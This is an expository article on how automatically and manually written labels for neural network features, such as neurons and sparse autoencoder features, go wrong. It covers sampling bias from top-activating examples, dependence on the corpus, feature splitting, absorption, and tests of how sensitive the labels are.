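# Errors and biases in naming the features that neural networks learn

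## What a learned feature is and what its label claims

Feature labelling means attaching short descriptions in ordinary language to the internal units of a neural network. A researcher, or more often a second language model, looks at the texts on which a unit responds most strongly and writes down what they seem to have in common, such as "plural nouns" or "deception". Other people then rely on that label when they search the network for a concept, alter its behaviour or judge whether it is safe. The label is a guess from a small sample, and such guesses are wrong often enough that there is a research literature on the errors.

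### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a beginner's introduction from Google, calls this output the layer's activation. Researchers also use the word for a single entry in the list. A unit's activation is the number it takes on one token, and the unit "fires" when that number is above zero.

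The most obvious unit to study is the neuron. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it as one intermediate dimension of a feed-forward layer, a standard component of current language models. It computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Neurons are already part of the network, so researchers don't have to build anything to find them. But many neurons, though how many is disputed, appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A short label describes such a neuron poorly.

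The usual explanation is superposition. A network with a few thousand numbers per layer has to represent far more concepts than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from the hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A high-dimensional space has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so the network can fit the extra concepts in. Concepts are then spread across many neurons, and a single neuron helps represent many of them. If that is right, researchers should label directions rather than individual neurons.

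A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give its two steps in the standard form:

`f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)`

`x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec`

Here `x` is the list of numbers that one layer of the model produced at one token. The encoder matrix `W_enc` has one row per feature, and multiplying it by `x` measures how strongly `x` points along each row. The constants in `b_enc` shift each result up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. This gives `f`, a list much longer than `x`, in which each entry is the activation of one feature. The second equation approximates `x` from `f`. Each column of `W_dec` is a direction in the same space as `x`. The SAE multiplies each column by its feature's activation, then adds the results and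 the constants in `b_dec` to get the approximation, `x_hat`.

Training pushes `x_hat` towards `x` while a penalty on the entries of `f` keeps most of them at zero. In Anthropic's three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. People can often name the resulting features, but this is an empirical finding, since nothing in the training objective refers to meaning. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) objects to labelling methods that assume every feature has a meaning to name.

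### What a feature page shows

Most outsiders meet these features on Neuronpedia, which Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes as a public database of data from inside models. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a page puts the label beside the feature's top-activating examples, the passages from a chosen body of text on which its activation is highest. It also lists the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely as the model's next word, and offers a box where readers can try text of their own. The Neuronpedia page for feature 6548 in layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, includes the following:

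| Part of the page | Content |
|---|---|
| Labels from three explainers (the language models that write labels) | "references to density in various contexts"; "density"; "density of things" |
| Most promoted tokens | densities, density, packs, Denny, DENSITY, denso, Pack |
| Most suppressed tokens | reaper, Annal, adaptiveStyles, Copernicus, Pipes |
| How often the feature fires | on 0.384% of tokens |
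| Size of the dictionary | 16,384 features, of which about 78 fire on an average token |

Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "Golden Gate Bridge". They print five of the twenty passages that activate it most strongly, and all five name the bridge. One is about a park next to the bridge, and another is about a plan to reach it before sunset. A reader who sees only these passages will have little doubt about the label. The feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments.

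The promoted tokens are calculated from the model's weights, without any example text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculation that normalises the feature's direction and multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's final internal numbers into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The feature promotes tokens with high scores and suppresses those with low scores. The method skips every layer between the feature and the output, so it gives only a rough idea of the feature's effect. On the "density" page, five of the top ten tokens are forms of that word and three are forms of "pack", which none of the labels mentions.

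Different explainers can produce conflicting labels for the same feature. The Neuronpedia page for a feature in layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B has labels from three explainers. One label describes the feature as firing on the token "Gibbs", and another describes it as firing on the symbol "%%", particularly in code. The third is the list "Gibbs Free, bioaccumulation kinetics, Sweet Sixteen, Customer Reviews". The page gives no score for any of them.

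A person could probably work out what that feature responds to in a few minutes, but there are too many features to check them all by hand. Kim and colleagues put the typical SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of ten models, some with up to a million features each. Neuronpedia has pages for more than 64 million features from that release alone, including those from transcoders, a related tool. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 270 hours to check the smallest of these SAEs and about 280 working years to check Anthropic's largest. Researchers who inspect features by hand therefore look at a sample, typically around a hundred, and everyone else reads labels. Neuronpedia lets visitors search 50 million features by the meaning of their labels. Its blog recommends labels as a way to understand a feature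 without reading its examples, but acknowledges that there are "many times" when automatic labelling gets a feature wrong.

### Three claims in one label

Someone who finds the word "density" beside a feature will usually take it to mean all of the following:

- **The firing claim:** the feature fires when the text contains what the label describes, and stays at zero otherwise.
- **The identity claim:** the label picks this feature out from the others.
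- **The use claim:** the label says what the model uses the feature for.

These are separate claims about the world, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

The firing claim, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) state it in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, is that a neuron activates on "all and only" the strings its label covers. For one neuron they tested, the label "days of the week" failed on both counts. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A faithful label would be true over the feature's whole range, including weak activations and texts that nobody sampled. Templeton and colleagues report that the "only" half is easier to measure. They could grade the texts on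 which a feature fired, but had more difficulty measuring how reliably it fires on text that fits the label.

A label can correctly describe every example it was based on and still be a poor predictor of when the feature fires. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss a feature in Gemma-2-9B that Neuronpedia labels as coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions. A sentence written to match that label, about a button in an HTML template, produced an activation of exactly 0. A sentence about the core library of Dart, a programming language, produced 135.54, well above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.589. One sentence of each kind is weak evidence, and He and colleagues chose the case to showcase their own method. Still, the mismatch is easy to explain. Dart code is programming, so the Neuronpedia label probably did describe the examples,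 but it was far too broad.

The firing claim can also fail for a feature whose purpose is clear. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model output words associated with reputation, but they could find no simple description of the inputs that activate it (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2025). "Reputation" describes the feature's effect well, and this might even be the only feature in its dictionary with that effect, but a reader who expected it to fire on passages about reputation would often be wrong.

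*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) gives the clearest figures on the identity claim. It reanalysed 722 features from two small models, which human experts had labelled for an earlier study, and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, and 82.1% of features shared a label with at least one other. Singling out one of 722 features takes log2(722), or about 9.5, bits of information, and the labels supply 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader, in effect, choosing among about seven candidates (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

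The labels may still be accurate, since each of the 101 features may well fire on plural nouns and help the model choose a plural verb. The experts' own notes record differences that the label leaves out, such as that one feature fires in "algebra contexts" and another mainly on the objects of prepositions. The rate of 82.1% is probably higher than it would be for features in general, because nearly all of the most common labels in this collection concern grammatical number and gender. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as badly, since explainers work from fewer examples, but did not test this. In any case, a dictionary of a million features will run out of natural three-word descriptions rather quickly.

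The use claim is the one most likely to mislead someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. A label describing those sentences would pass a test of when the feature fires, and it could be specific enough to identify the feature too. But the feature promotes the concept of war in the output, and they conclude that it serves phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who amplified the feature to get more text about business would therefore get a different result.

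The equations for the SAE show why this can happen. A feature's row of `W_enc` determines when it fires, and its column of `W_dec` determines what it adds to the model's activity when it does. These are separate weights, and the equations don't require them to match. In some SAEs they largely match, as Liu and Deng found for Gemma 2. But in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, they found that many features in the early layers correspond to recognisable input tokens and almost none to output tokens, while in the late layers the pattern reverses. They add that a feature may also work by changing which earlier words the next layer attends to, in which case it need not correspond to any recognisable input or output token. Top-activating examples record only when a feature fires, so they give no direct information about its effects.

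### A short history of naming features

Researchers began by naming the units of image networks. In 2017 David Bau and colleagues matched neurons in vision models to a fixed list of visual concepts, and by 2022 Evan Hernandez and colleagues were generating free-form descriptions in words. Feldhus and Kopf point out that any fixed list may miss things the network has learned but nobody thought to include.

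According to *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), one of the earliest methods for language models dates from 2023, when Chandan Singh and colleagues described neurons in BERT, an older language model. Shortly afterwards, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label alone, a method known as simulation. Less than 1% of the labels scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1; Feldhus and Kopf give the number as 1,000, and Huang and colleagues as 1,700. When Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these high-scoring labels, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted the label, and the label covered only half of the strings on which the neurons fired. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role that the labels suggested.

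Later in 2023, researchers applied the same method to SAE features in very small models, and by 2024 they had applied it to features in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Cost also stopped being much of an obstacle. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its open pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Google DeepMind has since deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs, but it still releases new ones.

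The newest approach is to train a model to describe a feature directly from its internal representation, with no example texts in the prompt. Such models have usually learned from existing labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) graded its explainers against machine-written labels and then examined the apparent mistakes. Poor original labels accounted for 43.5% of them, and errors by the explainer for 27%. He and colleagues also begin with Neuronpedia's labels, but then reward their explainer when text written from a new label activates the feature strongly. Since the reward depends on the single highest activation, a label that covers only part of the feature's range can still get the maximum reward. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to grade features together with their reference labels and mark down any "vague umbrella label". *Natural Language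 Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) presents to Neuronpedia's users a type of model that translates another model's activations into English without an SAE. Lin and Chanin tried feeding these autoencoders SAE features anyway and got passable labels for some, but say that they have no idea why this works.

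## Choosing the examples from which a label is written

The "density" feature fires on 0.384% of tokens, or about 38,000 times in 10 million tokens of text. An explainer typically receives five to forty of those firings. A researcher first chooses the corpus to search, the length of each passage, the number of passages, and whether to show only the strongest firings or a sample of the whole range. Any of these choices can hide part of what the feature responds to.

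### The corpus

Labeling a feature from examples requires text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, for text that activated the roughly 131,000 features in each of their larger Gemma-2-9B SAEs. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With a version of the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired. The smaller SAEs, with 16,000 features, had fewer rare features on RedPajama-v2, which suggests that larger SAEs contain more features specific to one kind of text.

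A feature that never fires at least leaves a visible gap. It is harder to notice that a unit fires in two corpora on apparently different things. The classic demonstration comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, who ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT. The sources were questions from the website Quora, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's last layer turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the study treats each place in that list as a neuron. For a random selection of neurons, the researchers read the ten sentences with the highest values. Neuron 221 looked like this:

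| Source | Among the strongest sentences | What the neuron seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears | Song titles |
| Wikipedia question-answering | Sentences that open with a date, about a football stadium, the Battle of Britain and the band Queen | Historical events, or opening dates |
| Online novels | Characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat | Someone taking out an object |

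Any one of these rows would have supported a confident label. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources. Two annotators, who did not know which sets were random, both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten sets and 14% of the random sets. They also both found one in 82% of the top-ten sets for directions the researchers had picked at random. A clear pattern among the strongest sentences is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction for anything.

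Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. Sentences from the four sources also occupy separate regions, so the furthest sentences in each source come from a different neighbourhood. The annotators also added some error, with one reporting an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

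BERT has some directions that are stable across sources. In each of the four sources, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, in which the word became more common or rarer as the neuron's value rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

That result came from one layer of one small model, and it concerned whole sentences rather than tokens. Later work on SAE features supports the warning about corpora, but with less dramatic results. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labelled and scored features from two models using the Pile, C4 (a corpus of general web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. Average scores changed little across the four, with one common score ranging from 0.655 to 0.688 on the smaller model, but the ranking of individual features changed a great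 deal. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than two random selections would have, although both corpora are general web text.

A second random draw of examples from the same corpus changed the simulation ranking about as much, which suggests that much of the instability is sampling noise. The samples were small, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens (320,000 tokens) from each corpus. The labels' wording also stayed similar by the study's automatic measures, even where their scores changed. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore show that the choice of corpus affects which labels score well, but not that a typical SAE feature changes its apparent meaning as neuron 221 did. Paulo and colleagues found almost no difference in the typical label's score between RedPajama-v2 and the Pile.

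On a more charitable reading of the BERT result, a neuron that gets different labels from different corpora may still have one consistent effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists the result among the reasons why researchers gave up on neurons, then examines what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. A researcher with a corpus of security manuals and one with a corpus of theology would label this neuron differently, and both might miss the connection to the name. It is unknown whether anything similar unites the three versions of neuron 221.

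### The length and number of passages

Paulo and colleagues show the explainer passages of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. Suppose a feature fires where a contract contradicts an earlier clause. The passage would contain the later clause but not the earlier one, so the explainer would probably write something about contracts. Paulo and colleagues expect their method to miss features that depend on distant text, and leave them for later work. When they varied the passage length slightly, the median score over several hundred features hardly changed, but a median would not reveal a problem that affects only a few of them.

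The share of features that never fired also depended on how much text Gemma read at a time. It was 15% with 256 tokens and 5% with 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAEs.

Most pipelines also mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and the threshold for a mark can hide weak firings. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) marks a token if its activation exceeds 10% of the feature's maximum over the whole corpus, so a passage whose peak is below that level reaches the explainer with no marks. EleutherAI's pipeline instead marks tokens above 30% of the passage's own peak, according to *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026). Every activating passage therefore has a mark, but marks in weak and strong passages look the same unless the prompt also gives the activation values.

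Paulo and colleagues tried writing labels from 10, 20, 40 and 60 passages. They graded the labels by detection, in which a scorer reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. A random label gets about 0.51. The median scores were 0.71, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73, so there was little to gain beyond 40 passages. Some recent work uses far fewer, such as *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which writes each label from at most five top-activating samples.

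Simple arithmetic shows what a small sample can miss. If a pattern accounts for a share `p` of a feature's firings, the chance that `n` random examples contain no instance of it is

`(1 − p)^n`

A pattern behind 5% of firings has a 60% chance of being absent from 10 examples, 36% from 20 and 13% from 40. The formula assumes that the examples are chosen at random, but top-activating examples are not.

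### Only the strongest firings

A hypothetical feature fires 100,000 times in a corpus. It fires strongly 1,000 times, always on cooking measurements such as "two cups of flour". The other 99,000 times it fires weakly, on numbers of any kind, including prices, dates and football scores. The 20 passages with the strongest firings are all recipes, so an explainer shown only those writes "cooking measurements". That label fits every example the explainer was given but only 1% of the firings. Extending the sample to the top 1,000 passages wouldn't help, because those are all recipes too.

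*Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that most earlier methods concentrate on the highest activations in this way. Paulo and colleagues give a real example of the problem. Given the passages that activated a feature most strongly, the explainer wrote a label about buffers, things that separate or protect one thing from another. Given passages from the whole range of activations, it wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. On test passages from the whole range, the first label scored 0.74 on detection and the second scored 0.93.

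Broad sampling can also produce poor labels. For another feature, the explainer was given a random selection of passages and wrote a vague label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The pattern was obvious in the strongest passages, and the label based on them described food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89.

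Across more than 500 features, the median detection score was 0.72 for labels from top examples and 0.74 for labels from either kind of broad sample. That gap is tiny compared with the variation between features, as the middle half of scores spanned about 0.2 under every method. The choice of examples makes very little difference for the typical feature, though it matters a lot for some. Labels from top examples worked better for identifying text on which the feature doesn't fire, but their accuracy fell more on weak firings.

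Part of the advantage of broad sampling comes from the test, which drew examples equally from each tenth of the activation range. EleutherAI had got the same result in a similar comparison on GPT-2 in 2024, and noted that labels should score higher when they are written from examples that resemble those in the test.

Labels written from top examples did much worse in a small experiment that a forum user ran in 2026. It used 40 random features from an SAE on layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a label from each feature's five strongest examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the label to try to pick out the feature's 6th to 15th strongest examples from a mixture that included text from other features, and did little better than chance.

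For example, one feature's label mentioned the word "Redbubble" and common function words in instructions for Redbubble, a print-on-demand platform. The feature's three strongest examples discuss Redbubble and how to make money there. But the fourth, which the label already fails to describe, looks like the questions page of an online honey shop. The seventh is a release note for a bug fix, and the eighth is an encyclopedia-style article about Veerappan, an Indian forest bandit. No explainer could have guessed from the Redbubble examples that the feature would also respond to the article about Veerappan.

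The experiment is too small to show that such labels fail in general, and its scores are far below the median of 0.72 that Paulo and colleagues report for labels from top examples. Two other sets of labels, based on machine-written descriptions of the model's internal activity rather than on the passages, also scored near chance, so the problem may lie in the scoring or the features. The author suspects both the scoring and the labels. The author also later judged the split inadequate, because the first five examples do not show the explainer any of the weaker ones. Neuronpedia's standard version of the method uses twenty examples. Still, examples 6 to 15 are near the top of the ranking, and a label would have passed this test easily in the invented cooking case. For features like the Redbubble one, either activation drops steeply after the first few examples or the feature never had a single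 topic.

### How much the weak firings matter

One defense of top examples is that weak firings are mostly noise, and a label should describe the firings the model depends on. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence for this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. On every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

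If the cooking feature's 99,000 weak firings matter that little, then "cooking measurements" is a reasonable summary of what the feature does for the model. But the label is still a poor description of when the feature fires. Someone who searched for cooking texts by collecting every activation above zero would mostly find prices and dates.

The result also gives less support to top-20 labels than it first appears to, because Goodfire ranked neurons against one another on the same token rather than comparing each neuron's strong firings with its own weak ones. A firing that is weak for its neuron can still be among the strongest on that token, and so be kept.

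Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. For a neuron that is active on all of a million tokens, the top 3% is 30,000 firings, which twenty examples from the extreme end represent very poorly. The 97th-percentile threshold doesn't apply to SAE features. The "density" feature is zero on more than 99% of tokens, so even its weakest firing is above its 97th percentile.

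It is also unclear how far the 2.9% figure generalises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire tested only one model and left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. The post measured what share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share ranged from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. Even in the model Goodfire tested, it was 12% once the ranking included the untouched expert. These are still minorities, so the basic finding holds, but discarding 92% of activations would raise the loss more in other models.

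Average loss could also stay the same even if the model lost a behaviour that appears in only one document in a million. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the forum author testingthewaters asks what text Goodfire's results are based on, and lists kinds of text that an ordinary corpus may lack: system prompts, attempts to break a model's safeguards, gibberish, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. A firing that looks weak and useless on web text might matter on these other kinds of text.

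An older study of an image network measured the importance of weak firings more directly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. They ranked the images by the neuron's activation and computed

`TI(β) = (sum of |impact| over the top fraction β of images) / (sum of |impact| over all images)`

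where the impact on an image combines the changes in accuracy and loss. If every image mattered equally, `TI(β)` would equal `β`. The averages over all neurons were:

| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.522% |
| 2% | 10.22% |
| 10% | 31.42% |
| 50% | 77.46% |

Each of the top 15 images matters nearly nine times as much as an average image, which is consistent with Goodfire's view that strong firings count for more. But together they account for about a quarter of one percent of the neuron's total effect, and one well-known labelling method for image networks uses exactly 15 images. The calculation probably overstates the role of the weak range somewhat. It adds up absolute values, so small helpful and harmful changes accumulate even if they would cancel out in practice. It also concerns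 image neurons, which are much less sparse than SAE features. I expect the top examples of a typical SAE feature to account for a larger share, though not necessarily most of it.

### Sampling the whole range

The common remedy is to sample by quantile. A researcher sorts a feature's firings by strength, divides them into groups of equal size and takes a few examples from each. Kim and colleagues use four groups and take five examples from each. This guarantees some weak firings but can miss rare strong ones. In the cooking case, only 1,000 of the 25,000 firings in the strongest quarter are recipes, so the chance that five examples from that quarter include no recipes is 0.96^5, or about 82%.

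Dividing the activation range into bands of equal width avoids this, because rare strong firings then fall into their own bands. The table shows each method applied to the cooking feature, assuming that the strong firings are spread over the upper half of its range and the weak ones over the lower half.

| Method | Passages shown | Recipes among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 20 | 20 |
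| Random | 20 | 0.2 |
| Five from each of four equal-sized groups | 20 | 0.2 |
| Five from each of four equal-width bands | 20 | 10 |
| Ten strongest, plus five from each equal-sized group | 30 | 10.2 |

The random sample and the equal-sized groups would probably both produce the label "numbers". That label is true of all 100,000 firings but leaves out the feature's most distinctive property. It might also be too broad, and only negative examples (text on which the feature does not fire) could show this. Either of the last two methods would give the explainer a fair chance of writing "numbers, especially cooking measurements".

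Researchers have begun to use such mixtures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the explainer up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range, as in the table's last row. *Circuit Insights* divides the activations into 20 bins and samples them in a way that preserves rare, strong activations. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* uses four equal-width bands, but to test labels rather than write them. When a band contains too few passages, the method adds more top examples, which is sensible but brings back some of the original bias. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* groups the passages by strength in the prompt and adds a group of inactive documents, to show what changes as activation rises. However, it uses only ten documents per label, so each group contains very few.

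A short phrase may be the wrong format for a feature whose meaning changes with its strength, however good the sample. Oikarinen and Weng describe one ResNet-50 neuron that responds to snow and skiing at high activation and to dog-like animals at lower activation. Methods that looked only at the top images missed the dogs. Their alternative is to describe the neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

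`predicted activation = w1 × P(concept 1) + w2 × P(concept 2) + ...`

Each `P` is the probability that the concept appears in the image, taken from human labels or estimated by a second model. The description uses at most ten concepts, with weights fitted on images from the whole range of activation. For the cooking feature, if weak firings had a strength of about 1 and strong firings about 10, the description would be roughly "1 × number + 9 × cooking measurement". This covers every firing and predicts which ones will be strong.

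The better version of this method predicted activations in ResNet-50 that had a correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, twice that of the best earlier method. Oikarinen and Weng then ran the network with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. On a scale where 0 means no better than always using the neuron's average and 1 means a perfect substitute, the new descriptions scored 0.07 and the earlier ones 0.02 or less.

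## Deciding whether one label can fit the feature

A good sample of examples helps only if there is a short description for the explainer to find. Some features have none, and others have one that fits a hundred of their neighbours equally well. Features and names can fail to match in four ways:

| Mismatch | Example | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| One feature has several meanings | A neuron fires on quantities, on personal opinions and on the word "a" | A short label covers one meaning and omits the others |
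| One concept occupies several features | One feature fires on tokens that begin with "l", another on tokens that begin with "L" | "Starts with L" is too broad for both |
| A feature has unexplained exceptions | A feature fires on tokens that begin with "s", but not on "short" | "Starts with S" fits every example and is wrong about "short" |
| Many features share one name | 101 features have the label "plural nouns" | The label doesn't identify any of them |

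### One concept, several features

Large SAEs tend to divide concepts more finely than small ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Where a small SAE has one feature for mathematics, a larger one may have separate features for algebra and geometry.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used spelling to study splitting, because it is easy to check whether a token begins with "L". For each letter, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the token begins with that letter. They then looked for SAE features that detect the same property. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found two for "L". Feature 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 on those that begin with a capital "L".

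One test for a split is to train a classifier on the single most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. Each classifier is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when there are few false alarms and few misses. If an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, it counts as part of a split. The second feature for "L" exceeded that threshold, while a second feature for "N" made almost no difference.

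A split does little harm if the labels record it, as "tokens that begin with lowercase l" does. If the explainer drops "lowercase" and labels the feature "starts with L", someone who switches it off may not realize that tokens beginning with a capital L are unaffected. The number of pieces depends on the SAE as well as the model. Chanin and colleagues found more splits in SAEs with fewer active features per token, so changing that setting changes how many labels a concept needs.

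### Exceptions that never appear among the examples

In the same experiments, feature 6510 in an SAE for layer 3 looks like a detector of tokens that begin with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. In a list of such tokens, it fired on every one except "short", where feature 1085 fired instead. Feature 1085 responds to variants of the word "short", so its label would presumably be "short", with no mention of spelling.

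Chanin and colleagues checked whether feature 1085 was also supplying information about the first letter. Its direction has only a small component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth the size of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter much more than setting any other feature to zero. When they first deleted the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect. They call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

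The cause is the penalty that keeps most features at zero. Suppose that a general concept is present on 100 inputs and a more specific one on 20 of those, each at strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. An SAE can give each concept its own feature. Or the specific feature can point in the combined direction, which lets the general feature stay silent on those 20 inputs. The combined direction has length √2, so the specific feature then fires at about 1.41. Both arrangements reconstruct the activations perfectly, but their costs differ:

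| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the general feature fires | 100 | 80 |
| Inputs on which the specific feature fires | 20 | 20 |
| Total number of firings | 120 | 100 |
| Total activation | 120 | 108.3 |
| Penalty computed across inputs | 14.5 | 15.3 |

Standard training penalises either the number of firings or the total activation, and absorption reduces both. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one concept occur only alongside another, in the proportions used above, the general feature stopped firing wherever the more specific concept was present. The two unrelated features did not change.

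The last row of the table shows a penalty that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose as a remedy in *C2R*. It takes the square root of the sum of each feature's squared activations over all the inputs, then adds these values across features. Dividing one concept between two features increases the penalty, and here the separate arrangement has the lower total. Jin and colleagues apply the penalty only to pairs of features with similar directions, since otherwise it would merge unrelated concepts. They report that it reduces splitting and absorption without worsening the reconstruction. It may help with future SAEs, but most existing labels belong to features trained without it.

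Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where the general feature still fires weakly or where several specific features together take its place. It also stops at layer 17, because after that the model has already copied the spelling information to a later token. However, first letters are an extreme case, since every word in the vocabulary is a potential exception.

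A labeller can't find this exception by looking at activating examples. "Short" is absent from both the strong and the weak firings of feature 6510, so sampling the whole range doesn't help. Someone has to think of text that ought to activate the feature and test whether it does.

### How often a clean-looking feature stays silent

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, automated that search. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature, ten of them from the top of its activation range, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. They then ran the new texts through the model and measured the feature's sensitivity, which is the share of those texts that activate it. In their example, one original passage is about an expensive Japanese watermelon, and one new text lists watermelon among the ingredients of a sorbet.

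The prompt contained no label. In early trials, adding a machine-written label had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, even though the prompt already contained the passages and a label could in principle only have added information. Tian and colleagues suspect that the labels were sometimes too general.

The main test used an SAE with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well. A researcher would have considered the cleanest features to be the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test. But 82 of them (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. If one of those 23 had the label "harmful requests" and every example fitted, a reader would expect it to fire on the next harmful request and would be wrong about four times in five.

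To test whether the new texts were simply poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed annotators 62 that had failed to activate an interpretable feature, mixed with real activating passages and texts written for other features. The annotators, who included one of the researchers, didn't know which were which. They rated 79% of the non-activating texts and 83% of the real passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, and called only one of the non-activating texts "unrelated". So the new texts do resemble the examples, as far as people can tell. The feature may still respond to some regularity that people don't notice, but a label written by a person would miss it too.

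The study kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 features it sampled from the million-feature SAE. It required each feature to have 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and it dropped features that no longer fired when the passage was cut to about 21 tokens. The 6% figure therefore applies to fairly common features that depend on nearby text, and nobody knows the rate for the rest.

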